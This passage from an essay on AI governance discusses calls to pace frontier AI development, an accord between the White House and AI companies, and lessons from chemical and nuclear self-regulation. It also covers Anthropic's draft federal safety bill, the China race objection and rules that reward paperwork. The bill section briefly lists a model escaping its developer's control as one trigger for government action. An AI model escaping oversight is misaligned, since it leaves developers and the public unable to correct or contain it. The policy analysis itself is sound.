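Even a cautious board may continue development if it expects its rivals to race. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and cooperating internationally. He thought an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment research. Employees of AI companies made their own appeal in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Such a letter has no legal force, but it may influence developers because they compete hard for researchers and cannot easily replace many at once.

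OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported Amodei's call, while President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic did not obviously slow down. It finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October. This does not contradict Amodei's essay, which asked everyone to slow down together. It also matches the case in the race game where developers would sign a binding agreement but won't stop alone. Companies that agree to limit their output may break antitrust law, so the developers would probably need the government's approval.

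On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee, but no court can enforce these promises and none of them limits the pace of development. The accord may have had some effect, since both Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's announcement of its four assessors cited it. But OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier promise of employee-like access, and thezvi worries that the company is using the accord's weaker commitments to retreat from that promise.

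The chemical industry's experience suggests that voluntary safety commitments need penalties to work. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that the programme's members improved their environmental performance more slowly than companies that had not joined. At the time, the programme had no real penalties for members that ignored it. After the Three Mile Island accident, the US nuclear industry had more success with an institute that inspects and rates every plant. A poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs, and a federal regulator can close a plant that doesn't improve.

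### Anthropic's draft federal bill

The companies that understand AI best also have the most to gain by shaping the rules. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Marc Andreessen's investment firm have funded Leading the Future, a political group that wants national AI rules in place of separate state laws.

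Anthropic's draft would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular outside evaluation. But the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would need an order from a federal judge in Washington. The draft would override state laws on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

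Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, adds that an order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its case again to renew it. He thinks it is unclear whether even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction the following year would count as imminent.

*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes two legal experts who disagreed about the draft. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale called it "astonishingly bad". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thought it was "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, but weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives.

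Anthropic had a plausible reason to limit federal power in its draft bill. The Trump administration had banned it from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. But this does not explain why the draft would also weaken state powers. In June Anthropic had said that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft by saying that it would leave state liability and whistleblower laws in place, and said that Anthropic would revise the section on state powers, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

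Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general ask the same court to stop a model. The president, whether hostile or friendly, would then not have sole control over that power and could not prevent others from using it. Anthropic should find this change easy to accept if its main fear is political abuse, but it will probably resist if it mainly wants to avoid being stopped.

### Would slowing down help China?

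A delay by American developers could let Chinese rivals overtake them if it lasted longer than the Americans' lead. If the Americans were nine months ahead, they could pause for six months and keep a lead, but they would lose it during Amodei's extra year or two unless Chinese developers slowed down too. Chinese developers might do so without an agreement if they depend on copying American discoveries. Otherwise, a pause that long would need an international agreement and a way to check that both sides kept it.

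The objection is much weaker against audits and whistleblower laws, which need not delay development. Apollo's staff can study OpenAI's models while training continues. Stronger security rules could even protect an American lead, since anyone who stole a model would catch up at once.

### Rules that reward paperwork

A company can satisfy many rules by producing documents. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own published safety framework. Anthropic, with third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The law also penalises developers for breaking their promises but not for making weak ones, so a developer's lawyers have reason to recommend vague promises. The thin document that Anthropic published to comply with SB 53 is an example of what can result.

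Planning rules can still change what companies do. Some US states required factories to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals, and several of those states didn't require them to carry out the plans. Lori Bennear found in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) that factories in states with planning rules reduced their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere, but she could detect the effect for only about six years. One explanation is that managers found cheap improvements once they had to look for them, and later plans added little. An auditor could check whether an AI company is still looking for improvements by picking a recent security alert and tracing what staff did about it.
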